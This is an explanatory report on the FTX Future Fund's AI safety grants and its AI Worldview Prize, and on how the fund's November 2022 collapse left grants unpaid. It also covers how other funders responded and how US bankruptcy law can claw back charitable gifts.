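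By June the fund had also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to individual university students for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. It reported more than 30 grants, not all for AI, to people building their skills or changing careers, and some of the students may be in both counts. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of salary and computing. These grants come to between $10,000 and $13,000 a month, which is generous for someone early in a research career, although Peng's also had to cover computing. People on such grants usually had no other income and no reserves, unlike organisations with several donors.

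### The AI Worldview Prize

The fund probably never paid out its largest offer of money for AI work. On 23 September 2022 Beckstead announced prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for writing that changed the fund's views on AI. He thought others had not examined the fund's assumptions closely enough, and that the whole concern about AI might be "a misguided sideshow". Better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The contest was also one of the fund's tests of new ways of giving.

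Beckstead published his own probabilities for three claims, along with how far an entry would have to move each of them to win $500,000.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Prize for lowering it to | Prize for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI is developed by 2070, losing control of it will cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will be developed by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
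| AGI will be developed by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Beckstead defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by imagining a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AI that changed the economy or the world as profoundly would also count, even if it could not do every job. Moving the probability of either of the first two claims below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

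He described the percentages as fair betting odds and did not claim to have derived them from a detailed model. For the 2043 figure, he started from Tom Davidson's general calculation of how often long-running research efforts succeed, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He then allowed for continued progress in hardware and algorithms, and for great uncertainty about how much computing AGI would need. Recent progress in AI had impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years. He based the risk figure mainly on Joe Carlsmith's analysis, though he thought Carlsmith's final estimate was perhaps a little low.

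Beckstead acknowledged that much of this came from reports by Open Philanthropy, his former employer. The two biggest funders of AI safety therefore shared a worldview and much of the evidence for it. A mistake in those reports could have misdirected both funders, which was a good reason to pay outsiders to look for one.

To win the largest prizes, an entrant had to change the mind of the person judging the contest, which was an obvious weakness in the rules. Beckstead accepted that people might doubt whether a funder that had spent tens of millions on AI would admit a mistake. The fund therefore asked Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the entrant would get at least $200,000. Beckstead noted that the superforecasters'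 records were for much shorter periods than the contest's questions covered, so he treated them as an impartial jury, not as experts on AI.

Another objection was that the prizes rewarded disagreement. Someone who agreed with the fund's 15% estimate could not win a prize for changing it. The fund partly addressed this by offering $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions, whatever its conclusion, and another $200,000 for the standard critique of the fund's position.

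If nobody won a large prize, the fund promised at least three awards of $50,000 and three of $15,000, or $195,000 in total. It would pay most of the millions it had announced only for an extraordinary argument. FTX went bankrupt six weeks before the contest was due to close on 23 December. Beckstead, who had by then resigned, added a note to the announcement saying that payment now seemed very unlikely.

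People had already begun to write essays. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page collects essays by Katja Grace, by Steven Byrnes, by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, and by others. Some made the kinds of challenge Beckstead had asked for. Grace set out counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk from AI, and Barak and Edelman argued that AI would change the world but would not take it over through superior long-term strategy.

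Open Philanthropy took up the idea in March 2023. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 across six prizes for essays on the 2043 question and the risk question, but dropped the question about 2100. The contest accepted essays first published after 23 September 2022, so that people who had started work for the Future Fund's contest could still enter. The total was much smaller than the Future Fund's $1.5 million prizes, but slightly more than the Future Fund had guaranteed.

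Open Philanthropy gave the two first prizes, of $50,000 each, to sceptical essays. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly jump but its good behaviour does not carry over. David Wheaton won one of the second prizes for arguing that an AI system was less than 1% likely to become deceptively aligned by default, which means only pretending to share its developers' aims. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to a forecasting tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

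### Compared with Open Philanthropy

According to the overview, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and $336 million since 2017. That averages between $40 million and $50 million a year, a better measure than any single year because Open Philanthropy tends to record long grants all at once. The Future Fund approved about $32 million for AI safety in five months, a faster rate than Open Philanthropy's average.

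The fund probably would not have kept up that pace without changing how it worked. Its early months included its only open call and a few large grants. Over a whole year, it was probably the second-largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, not far behind the largest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which usually ranks second, gave the field about $30 million in 2023.

Up to June, the Future Fund's average AI grant was about $263,000, close to Open Philanthropy's median but less than a sixth of its average. The Future Fund therefore reached many more people per million dollars and gave a larger share of its money to students and small projects.

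It is harder to judge how large the fund's AI safety giving might have become. If the fund had given the $100 million to $1 billion it hoped to give in its first year, and AI had kept its 15% share, AI safety would have received between $15 million and $150 million. The upper figure is more than the $111.2 million that *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts for the entire field in 2024.

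## The collapse of November 2022 and the grants left unpaid

FTX failed in November, but Alameda had been in trouble since the spring, when crypto prices fell. Its assets minus its debts dropped from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion in June 2022, according to *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court's opinion upholding the conviction. Alameda's lenders started asking for their money back, and Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money.

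### From the leak to the bankruptcy

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of a private Alameda balance sheet. *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur* (Allison, 2022) reported that Alameda had held $14.6 billion of assets on 30 June, much of it in FTT, a token issued by FTX itself. *FTX began to unravel one year ago today* (Blockworks, 2023) puts the FTT at nearly $6 billion, about 40% of the total. Alameda had pledged much of it as security for loans, so a fall in the price of FTT would hurt Alameda's lenders and also FTX, which had secretly lent its customers' deposits to Alameda. Ellison replied on Twitter that the balance sheet covered only some of Alameda's companies and left out more than $10 billion of assets.

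On Sunday 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell all its FTT, worth more than $500 million. Binance held so much FTT because Zhao had once owned a fifth of FTX. *Behind FTX's fall, battling billionaires and a failed bid to save crypto* (Berwick and Wilson, 2022) reports that he bought the stake for about $100 million in 2019 and that Bankman-Fried bought it back in 2021 for about $2 billion, partly in FTT. FTX, which normally paid out tens of millions of dollars a day, now had to pay out about $6 billion in customer withdrawals in 72 hours.

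Bankman-Fried tweeted on Monday that FTX was fine and its assets were fine. The same day, he asked Zhao by phone for a rescue. Wang later testified that FTX did not have enough to cover withdrawals. Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had believed the tweet because he thought Alameda's assets still exceeded its debts by about $10 billion. Even if that was true, FTX could not have paid customers that week with assets that took months to sell.

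On Tuesday morning he told staff that withdrawals were "effectively paused", according to Lang's *How Binance's plan to buy FTX unfolded in a matter of days*. Shortly after 11 a.m. in New York he announced that Binance would buy the exchange, apart from its American arm. The price was several billion dollars, though the exchange had been valued at $32 billion in January. The two companies had signed only a non-binding letter of intent, so either could still back out. FTT fell from nearly $17 at the start of the day to as low as $4.23. That afternoon an FTX support employee confirmed on Telegram that customers could no longer withdraw any cryptocurrency. A news story about this is an exhibit to the *Affidavit of Christina R. Rolle* (2022), a court filing by the Bahamian securities regulator.

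On Wednesday 9 November, Binance pulled out of its plan to buy FTX, citing its checks on the company and news reports of mishandled customer funds and American investigations. On Thursday, Bankman-Fried apologised publicly and said that Alameda would close. The same day, the Bahamian authorities froze the assets of FTX's local subsidiary, and the Future Fund's team resigned. FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November, and John J. Ray III, known for his work on the failed energy company Enron, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive. About $8 billion of customers' deposits was missing.

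### The resignation letter

All five members of the team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, signed the letter. Some accounts date it to 11 November, but by 8 a.m. in New York that day Reynolds had reported that they had resigned on Thursday 10 November. The team wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. They also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had been paying for it. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders but avoided asserting that there had been any, since they were still following the story in the news.

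The letter included no total for the unpaid commitments, no list of the grants affected, and no advice for people who already had their money, many of whom would soon face difficult decisions. The team gave an email address and promised to answer questions as private individuals, though they probably had few answers. According to Fortune (2022), MacAskill said on Twitter that he had not been in touch with anyone at FTX since its troubles became clear, except to email his resignation.

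### Approved grants that never arrived

A grantee's position depended on how far the paperwork had got. The founder of the Altruistic Agency, a software developer, had an approved grant but no signed agreement. He had spent the first half of 2022 giving free technical help to about 45 organisations and individuals in effective altruism, some of them working on existential risk. One of them turned out to be a Future Fund regrantor, who encouraged him to apply for enough money to hire a developer and a director of operations. As he explains in *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, he was setting up a Belgian foundation to receive the grant, but the type he had chosen needed approval by royal decree. Until he had that approval, he could not open a bank account or finish the fund's checks.

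He learned on 9 November, a day before the team resigned, that the fund had stopped paying out. His budget for the next year was gone, and so was the employment contract that would have met Belgium's residency requirements. He said the money had never really been "committed". But he thought he had narrowly avoided something worse, because the slow paperwork had kept him from signing anything with FTX or building an organisation on its money.

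An approval like his probably could not have been enforced in court. In American and English law, a promise to make a gift is not normally a contract, because the recipient gives nothing in return. Someone who had left a job or moved country because of the promise could have argued that this made it binding, but would have had to prove it. A signed agreement to do particular work in exchange for the money would have supported a stronger claim.

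Even a grantee with a binding agreement could expect little. The grantee would be an unsecured creditor, someone owed money with no particular asset set aside to cover the debt, and would claim a share of what was left alongside customers who were missing $8 billion. If the estate could pay 20 cents on the dollar, for example, a researcher owed $100,000 would get $20,000, perhaps years later. It was also hard to know whom to claim against, because several entities had paid grants. One of them, FTX Foundation Inc., had not filed for bankruptcy, but it depended on companies that had.

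In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) reported for Reuters that Korbinian Kettnaker had won a $158,000 grant for a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. He started in October, expecting the money to arrive before his first end-of-term bill. Fees and living costs came to about £45,000 a year. He did not at first connect the news of FTX's collapse with his own funding. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He couldn't, so he asked it to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February. Doctoral students are unusually exposed when a funder collapses, because universities charge fees from the first term and few other funders award money in the middle of the year.

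*Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (Daily Nous, 2022) warned that the collapse threatened several philosophy projects, mostly on AI, effective altruism and humanity's long-term prospects.

Some grantees had received one instalment and were waiting for the next. The rest of the money was not coming, and the estate might ask for the first instalment back. Some organisations might already have hired people for the full length of the grant. On 16 November, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had not received some or all of their money, and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors.

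### Money that people were afraid to spend

Grantees with FTX money in the bank did not know whether they could keep it. Bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim some of the payments a company made before it failed, and those made in the 90 days before the filing, from about 13 August, seemed most likely to be reclaimed. A student with $30,000 left for the spring, for example, could keep spending it and risk having to repay it, or stop work and perhaps learn later that repayment would not be required.

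Many also felt uneasy about keeping money that might have come from FTX's customers. One American grantee told Howcroft about trying to return more than $150,000. Another was deciding what to do with $6,000 of unspent grant money (*FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite*). Unlike the Alignment Research Center, most individual grantees had no other donors to replace what they set aside.

Returning the money was difficult, partly because it was unclear in the first days who should receive it. A commenter from Lightcone wrote below the resignation letter that he was seriously thinking of returning a good deal of Lightcone's funding, but not to FTX, which he feared was being hacked or was staging a hack on itself. He hoped to find a way to directly help the people who had lost money. Tax was another problem. One commenter on *Process for returning FTX funds announced* described an American whose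 grant counts as self-employment income for 2022 and who repays it in a later year. That person could owe Social Security and Medicare taxes on the grant, get no tax benefit from repaying it, and end up worse off than if they had never received it.

Other grantees had already spent the money on salaries, rent or research, and could return it only by finding the same amount elsewhere. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended them in a forum post on 12 November, which *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* summarises. He treated a grant spent this way as pay for work already done, and urged people not to harm themselves by returning it. His argument was moral and practical, and gave grantees no protection if the estate sued.

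On 5 February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and warned that it could sue those who did not. The announcement did not specifically mention the Future Fund, and FTX declined to tell Reuters whether the foundation was part of the bankruptcy. Grantees had to work out for themselves whether the request applied to them.

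By April, Mark Felger, a lawyer at Cozen O'Connor, had heard from about a dozen grantees in Europe and the United States who had each received between $100,000 and $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims, and Felger could not say how hard it would pursue smaller sums. Grantees with less money at stake faced the same uncertainty and were less able to pay a lawyer. For most of them, the uncertainty lasted until the deadline passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, anyone should be safe if the estate had not sued them by then and they had not signed an agreement giving it more time.

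The number of people who went through this is unclear. The grantee who was trying to return more than $150,000 believed, based on the numbers in online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That estimate seems high, because by mid-June the fund had made only 119 grants of under $50,000 for all purposes, and not all of those went to students. But regrantors kept making grants through the summer, so the number could have grown a lot by November.

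### How much went unpaid

Nobody seems to have published a total for the money that the fund promised but never paid. The New York Times' figure of more than $530 million does not separate unpaid grants from paid ones. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* notes that it covers money "given or promised" to over 70 AI organisations.

The fund's own announcements are not much better, because they are incomplete and include some grants that the recipients refused. Howcroft used them to calculate that university projects in all subjects had received more than $13 million, including at least 20 grants of over $100,000 to researchers at leading universities. But the fund did not pay every grant it announced. In May it offered MITRE, an American research organisation, $485,000 for work on defence against biological weapons, and listed the grant on its website. MITRE decided not to finalise the grant and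 asked the fund to take it off the list, as Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's red flags were seen in all corners of his empire* reports. The website Our World in Data also turned down an offer after checking it, and neither organisation would say why.

The fund had approved about $32 million in AI safety grants by the start of August. The Center for AI Safety, Lightcone and the Alignment Research Center together received almost $12 million. If all of that was part of the $32 million, at most about $20 million of those grants went unpaid. The true figure is probably much lower, because many smaller grantees were also paid. This estimate excludes grants approved after 1 August, whose recipients were the most likely to still be waiting for their money in November.

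## How AI safety organizations replaced the lost money, 2022 to 2024

When FTX failed, AI safety groups lost the Future Fund's grants and the much larger giving that people had expected from it in later years. They also lost money because the remaining funders became more cautious, now that everyone who had relied on FTX needed money from them.

*Overall Open Philanthropy funding* guesses that 50% to 80% of the $160 million given by September 2022 went to longtermist causes, or between $80 million and $128 million in about half a year. It also doubts that Open Philanthropy had enough staff to assess so many extra grants. In the spring MacAskill had mentioned other possible large donors, including a billionaire with no connection to FTX and about ten signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. These donors might give in later years, which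 did not help anyone waiting for an instalment in December.

### Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher bar

In the week FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments, including those for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX but would now have more projects to consider and would have to reject a larger share of them. He hoped to know within about a month how much larger that share would be.

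Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments during the pause. It also kept making some urgent grants, especially small ones that looked clearly good enough, and promised money to core grantees that a funding gap would badly disrupt. Established grantees therefore faced little risk in the short run. New groups hoping for a decision in December had to wait, though Karnofsky expected to fund many of them within three months.

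Two of Karnofsky's reasons were unrelated to FTX. The longtermist community was growing, and Open Philanthropy's spending was growing with it. Open Philanthropy's capital had also fallen over the year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. Karnofsky did not say how much it fell, and the amount is hard to estimate because press estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth from late 2022 left out money the couple had already moved into foundations. The estimates also varied, and Moskovitz remarked on Twitter that November that Forbes' figure was about half of Bloomberg's.

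The pause ended around December. Karnofsky announced this in a second post in January 2023, which also explained how Open Philanthropy had set its new bar. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and some that FTX-linked funders had made. For any two grants, they asked which they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes split a grant, because the first million dollars might do much more good than the second.

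They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the starting capital each year uses up the money in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% makes it last about 50. Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's available money. With a budget in mind, he divided the ranked grants into tiers. Staff would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and some tier 5 grants, such as those that took little time to investigate.

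Measured in dollars, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own recent longtermist grants reached tier 4 and about 70% reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules. He still expected total longtermist giving to stay flat or rise, and the guideline left room for spending to roughly double. But more people were competing for the money, and a project like those in the other 45% could lose its funding even if its work had not gotten worse.

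Some forum members thought Open Philanthropy was being too careful. One urged it to spend considerably more over the following year, and another agreed that a funder who expects to lower its bar later should lower it now. A third replied that many of the FTX projects might never find another donor, so keeping the weaker ones going could require years of support. This commenter preferred to give people three months of funding while they moved to other work. The underlying disagreement was about whether new donors would appear soon. Few did in 2023, but far more money was available by 2025, so in hindsight the people who wanted to spend faster had the stronger case.

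### Emergency money for grantees

Open Philanthropy opened a call for affected grantees on 16 November. It said it would judge them by the same standard as its other longtermist applicants, though it would count the benefits of stability in their favour. It kept the form short and asked applicants to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund. It put urgent, strong applications first and aimed to answer most others within six weeks.

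It did not plan to guarantee cover for grantees if the estate later asked for money back. A commenter explained that such a promise could backfire, because the estate would have more reason to sue a graduate student with no savings if a rich foundation had agreed to cover the student.

Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 for the career transitions of individual Future Fund grantees. That is a little over 2% of the $32 million the Future Fund had approved for AI safety, and would have supported about 25 people at $30,000 each. The total excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately, so it is only part of the replacement funding.

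The Survival and Flourishing Fund expanded an existing scheme in which about 20 volunteers, called speculation grantors, could recommend fast grants at any time of year from their own budgets. Tallinn doubled those budgets in response to the collapse, and the fund put the new total at about $10 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. A commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* understood the increase to be money brought forward from the fund's next regular round, not an addition to the total. This helped a group that would run out of money in January, at the expense of applicants later in the year. The scheme continued after the emergency, and in February 2025 the fund reported about 40 grantors with around $20 million.

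Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, moved fastest. On 13 November 2022, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, it offered Future Fund grantees less than $10,000 each to tide them over (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, 2022). The application form took under ten minutes to complete. The money came from Nonlinear's founders, individual donors and other sources unconnected with FTX, and the founders described the budget as small. They later closed applications and sent people to the larger funders. An anonymous commenter replied to the announcement with second-hand allegations about how Nonlinear treated its staff. Woods disputed them, and the argument may have put off some applicants and donors. It is unclear how many people the fund helped.

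Some readers of the blogger Scott Alexander, who runs his own grants programme, wanted to contribute. In an email that a reader posted on the EA Forum, he directed anyone with more than $250,000 to Open Philanthropy and everyone else to Nonlinear. He thought both would be unusually willing to help projects that looked marginal, to show that people doing charity work in effective altruism would not be abandoned. This view fits badly with Open Philanthropy's statement about its standards, and Alexander acknowledged that he knew only what was in the public posts.

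### Who was left out

Individuals had the fewest options. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could fund only charities and charity-hosted projects, and Nonlinear's limit would have covered at most a few months' living costs. Someone who needed a year's salary had to apply to Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which was already struggling with its workload. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund went from making 34 grants in 2020 to 263 between March 2022 and March 2023, and did not stay fast or reliable.

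Open Philanthropy's call covered work on AI, biosecurity and the longtermist community. The organization separately contacted some of the Future Fund's few global health and animal welfare grantees. Projects outside these areas had no obvious replacement funder.

The emergency programmes also did nothing specifically for people who had never taken FTX money. Some had deliberately stayed away, and one commenter argued that funders ought to reward them if they had done so because they saw through Bankman-Fried. Instead, they faced stricter standards and longer waits, as did anyone who would have first applied to the Future Fund in 2023. With regrantors gone, a student with a promising idea had lost the most likely source of a quick $10,000, but did not count as a victim of the collapse under any emergency programme.

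### What happened to AI safety groups

Lightcone had already spent almost all of its FTX grants. Habryka wrote that paying the bills for a renovation project in early 2023 left it with no money, and that it stayed in the red until about the third quarter. He asked its two biggest funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for money that Lightcone could return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing debts.

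In March 2023 Lightcone closed the Berkeley office where it had hosted AI safety researchers, which FTX grants had helped pay for. Its leaders said they wanted a clean break to rethink their relationship with the wider longtermist movement. The closure was therefore not due only to a shortage of money, though FTX contributed to both the shortage and the rethinking.

The loss of the Altruistic Agency's grant also hurt groups that had never dealt with FTX but had used the agency's technical help. In *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, the agency's founder estimated that six months of his help had saved the organisations he worked with at least 900 hours. The Alignment Research Center was much less affected because its other supporters replaced its FTX grant.

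AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, also closed in this period, but its closure is weak evidence of damage from FTX. The person who decided to close it attributed a significant part of the decision to bad experiences with EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, in a comment on *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), a post by Caleb Parikh, then EA Funds' only full-time employee. Another commenter planned to limit their safety work to a few hours a week and look for a well-paid job, partly to help fund the field.

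By Parikh's figures, the Long-Term Future Fund thought it could spend $1 million a month well in 2023 but expected only $120,000 a month from the public. Open Philanthropy, which had provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022, replaced its fixed grants with a promise to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. It made the change because both sides wanted the fund to be more independent. The match would raise the expected $120,000 a month to $360,000, leaving good projects worth $640,000 a month unfunded.

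Many of the applicants were recent graduates of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Habryka, who helped manage the fund, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen there. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects in one batch, far more than the fund could afford. The public appeal worked fairly well. By 13 September EA Funds had raised about $1.1 million for the fund, or $3.3 million with the match, and donors had used up the match by 21 December. But money in December was probably too late to prevent a funding gap for researchers whose programme had ended in August.

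One volunteer organiser suggested offering applicants a third of what they asked for instead of rejecting them. Parikh replied that the fund already adjusted budgets, but that applicants might feel unable to refuse a bad deal from a funder they depended on. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety workers took lower pay or lost their jobs because of FTX.

### How large the shock was

The table adds up what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety, in millions of dollars. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are much rougher. They are based on Open Philanthropy's average from 2017 to 2023 and on the assumptions that Tallinn gave as much in 2022 as in 2021, all of it for AI safety, and that two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's money went to AI, as in 2023. The fund's 2021 spending is taken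 to be the middle of the range it had hoped for. Some of its 2022 money is counted twice because it came from Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 48 | 48 | 46 | 63.6 |
| Tallinn, or the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 22 | 22 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4 | 8 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Future Fund | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 110 | 80 | 81 |

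On these numbers, AI safety funding fell by about a quarter in 2023, to slightly above its 2021 level. Almost all of the drop came from losing the Future Fund's money. The older funders kept the field at roughly its previous size but did not replace what FTX had added. The loss was much greater relative to the funding people had planned for.

Small projects did worse than the totals suggest. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $10 million to $12 million for all causes in 2022, depending on which EA Funds post one uses, then $6.7 million in 2023 and $5.4 million in 2024. The Future Fund's regrantors had funded the same kind of people, and that money was gone. Open Philanthropy gave more in 2024, but mostly in larger grants. It was also short of staff, with only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants in 2023, so more capital alone would not have got money to small applicants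 quickly.

Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, compiled inflation-adjusted grants across effective altruism. A commenter calculated from this data that longtermist giving, which includes biosecurity and other risks as well as AI, fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024. Jacco at first concluded that the whole movement's giving had been declining since FTX collapsed, but withdrew that after adding funders missing from the first version. A quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants suggested that funding for AI had grown while funding for other risks stayed about the same. One reader found it hard to believe that funding for other risks had held steady, because several well-known groups working on them had shrunk.

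### FTX, the market fall and ChatGPT

Some of the shortage would have happened even if FTX had been honest. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies both fell in 2022, which reduced the wealth of Moskovitz, Tallinn and many smaller donors. EA Funds partly blamed the markets for the drop in its donations, though it thought much of the drop was probably due to FTX, partly because other longtermist groups now had larger funding gaps and competed for the same donors. The market fall would have hurt an honest FTX too. Alameda had already lost most of its net worth by June 2022, so the Future Fund's most ambitious plans were probably unaffordable months before the bankruptcy.

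The Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety giving rose to $30 million in 2023, just after the crypto crash, and fell by more than half in 2024, when crypto prices were rising. Markets alone therefore don't explain the changes in funding.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the sudden public interest in AI brought in new kinds of funders. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, an industry group that included Google and Microsoft announced a $10 million safety fund, and OpenAI offered $10 million in research grants. The table omits these sums, so it understates how much money was available for safety by 2024. Most of this money could not replace a lost Future Fund grant, because the taskforce was part of the government and the industry fund concentrated on testing AI models.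 OpenAI's grants were open to individuals and students, but they arrived a year after the collapse. The new interest probably also led more people to apply to the existing funders, which would have lengthened the queue in 2023.

The shortage did not last. The funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025, a total that includes some double counting. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. The bulletin counts more kinds of work than the overview does, which exaggerates the rise from 2024 but could not account for all of it. Coefficient Giving alone expected to give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

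The Long-Term Future Fund still had money when it closed that year. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF*, its managers closed it because they believed they had more valuable things to do, now that many other funders made the kinds of grants that few had made when the fund started in 2017. They planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new programme that Habryka had set up. The rest went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, where individuals without connections can apply at any time.

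## How bankruptcy law can take back a charitable grant

AI safety groups that FTX had already paid worried about having to give the money back. Most grants are gifts, and an American bankruptcy estate can take back gifts made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and often in the four years before it. Many groups thought that only payments from the last 90 days were at risk, but the 90-day rule covers payments of debts.

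The rules are in Title 11 of the U.S. Code, usually called the Bankruptcy Code. They give powers to the trustee, who collects a bankrupt debtor's property and divides it among the creditors. FTX had no trustee, so the company used the same powers itself under its new chief executive.

To get a payment back, the estate asks a court to "avoid" the payment, which means to cancel it, and then to order someone to return the money or its value. In practice, an estate usually begins with a letter demanding repayment. If that fails, it can sue, and a charity that ignores the lawsuit will probably lose by default.

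### Preferences and the 90-day window

A preference is a payment of an existing debt shortly before bankruptcy that leaves one creditor better off than the others. Suppose a failing company has $100,000 left and owes two suppliers $100,000 each. If it pays one of them in full and files for bankruptcy the next day, the other gets nothing. The estate can undo the payment and give each supplier $50,000, even though the supplier that was paid did nothing wrong.

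The U.S. Supreme Court has summarized five conditions for undoing a payment: it benefited a creditor, settled an earlier debt, was made while the debtor was insolvent, came within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, and gave the creditor a larger share than the bankruptcy would have. For insiders, such as a company's directors, the window is a year. Section 547 of the U.S. Code's bankruptcy title presumes that the debtor was insolvent during the 90 days, and lets creditors keep ordinary business payments, such as those for a monthly electricity bill. Its current wording requires the estate to consider such defences before it tries to undo a payment.

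Someone who receives a gift is not a creditor, because the donor owed them nothing beforehand. A grant paid in September 2022 was therefore not a preference merely because of its date. But a grantee with a stronger legal right to the money was more exposed to a preference claim, because a binding grant agreement could make it a creditor. If an FTX company had signed an enforceable agreement in June to pay a university $100,000 in September, the September payment would have settled a debt, and the estate could have challenged it as a preference.

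### Fraudulent transfers

The main threat to a gift is a claim that it was a fraudulent transfer. Such a claim can succeed even if the recipient neither took part in a fraud nor knew about one. The rule goes back to an English statute of 1570. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code applies it to payments made in the two years before the filing. For FTX, that period began on 11 November 2020 and covered every grant the Future Fund made.

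A transfer is actual fraud if the debtor made it intending to "hinder, delay, or defraud" creditors. For example, a man who expects to lose a lawsuit might give his house to his brother so that the winner can't take it.

Constructive fraud requires no bad intention. The debtor must have received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for the payment. It must also have been insolvent at the time, become insolvent because of the payment, had too little capital left for its business, or expected to run up debts it couldn't pay. The reasoning is that people who give money away when they can't pay their debts are in effect giving away their creditors' money.

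A charity can hardly deny that the donor got too little in return. In *Charities*, the bankruptcy lawyer Phelps (2012) cites a 1986 Supreme Court ruling that a charitable contribution is essentially a transfer "without adequate consideration". A grantee might argue that its research was worth the money, or that the grant improved the donor's reputation. But the Bankruptcy Code defines value as property or the settling of a debt, so neither argument is promising.

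Insolvency is easier to dispute, because on paper Alameda still had more assets than debts in June 2022. A charity could have argued that Alameda was solvent when it paid the grant, and the estate could have replied that many of those assets were overvalued tokens.

An estate claiming actual fraud doesn't need to prove insolvency, but it has to show what the donor intended. This is easier if the donor ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, because courts often presume that a payment furthering such a scheme was fraudulent. In a case Phelps describes, a court-appointed receiver collecting property for a fraud's victims used this presumption to win $240,000 from the American Cancer Society. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2012 because the receiver had not shown that the scheme had paid any investors. Phelps noted that no judge had addressed the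 receiver's other claim, constructive fraud, which doesn't depend on the donor's intent.

Even in a proven Ponzi scheme, charitable gifts may not count as furthering the scheme. Tom Petters, a Minnesota businessman, ran a scheme of about $3.65 billion and gave some of the proceeds to colleges and charities. According to Phelps (2013), the court in his companies' bankruptcy regarded the charities as outliers in the scheme. It would still presume fraudulent intent if the giving was tied to the scheme's central business, for example by winning customers' goodwill. FTX was an exchange and did not fit the Ponzi pattern neatly, so its estate might have needed other evidence of intent.

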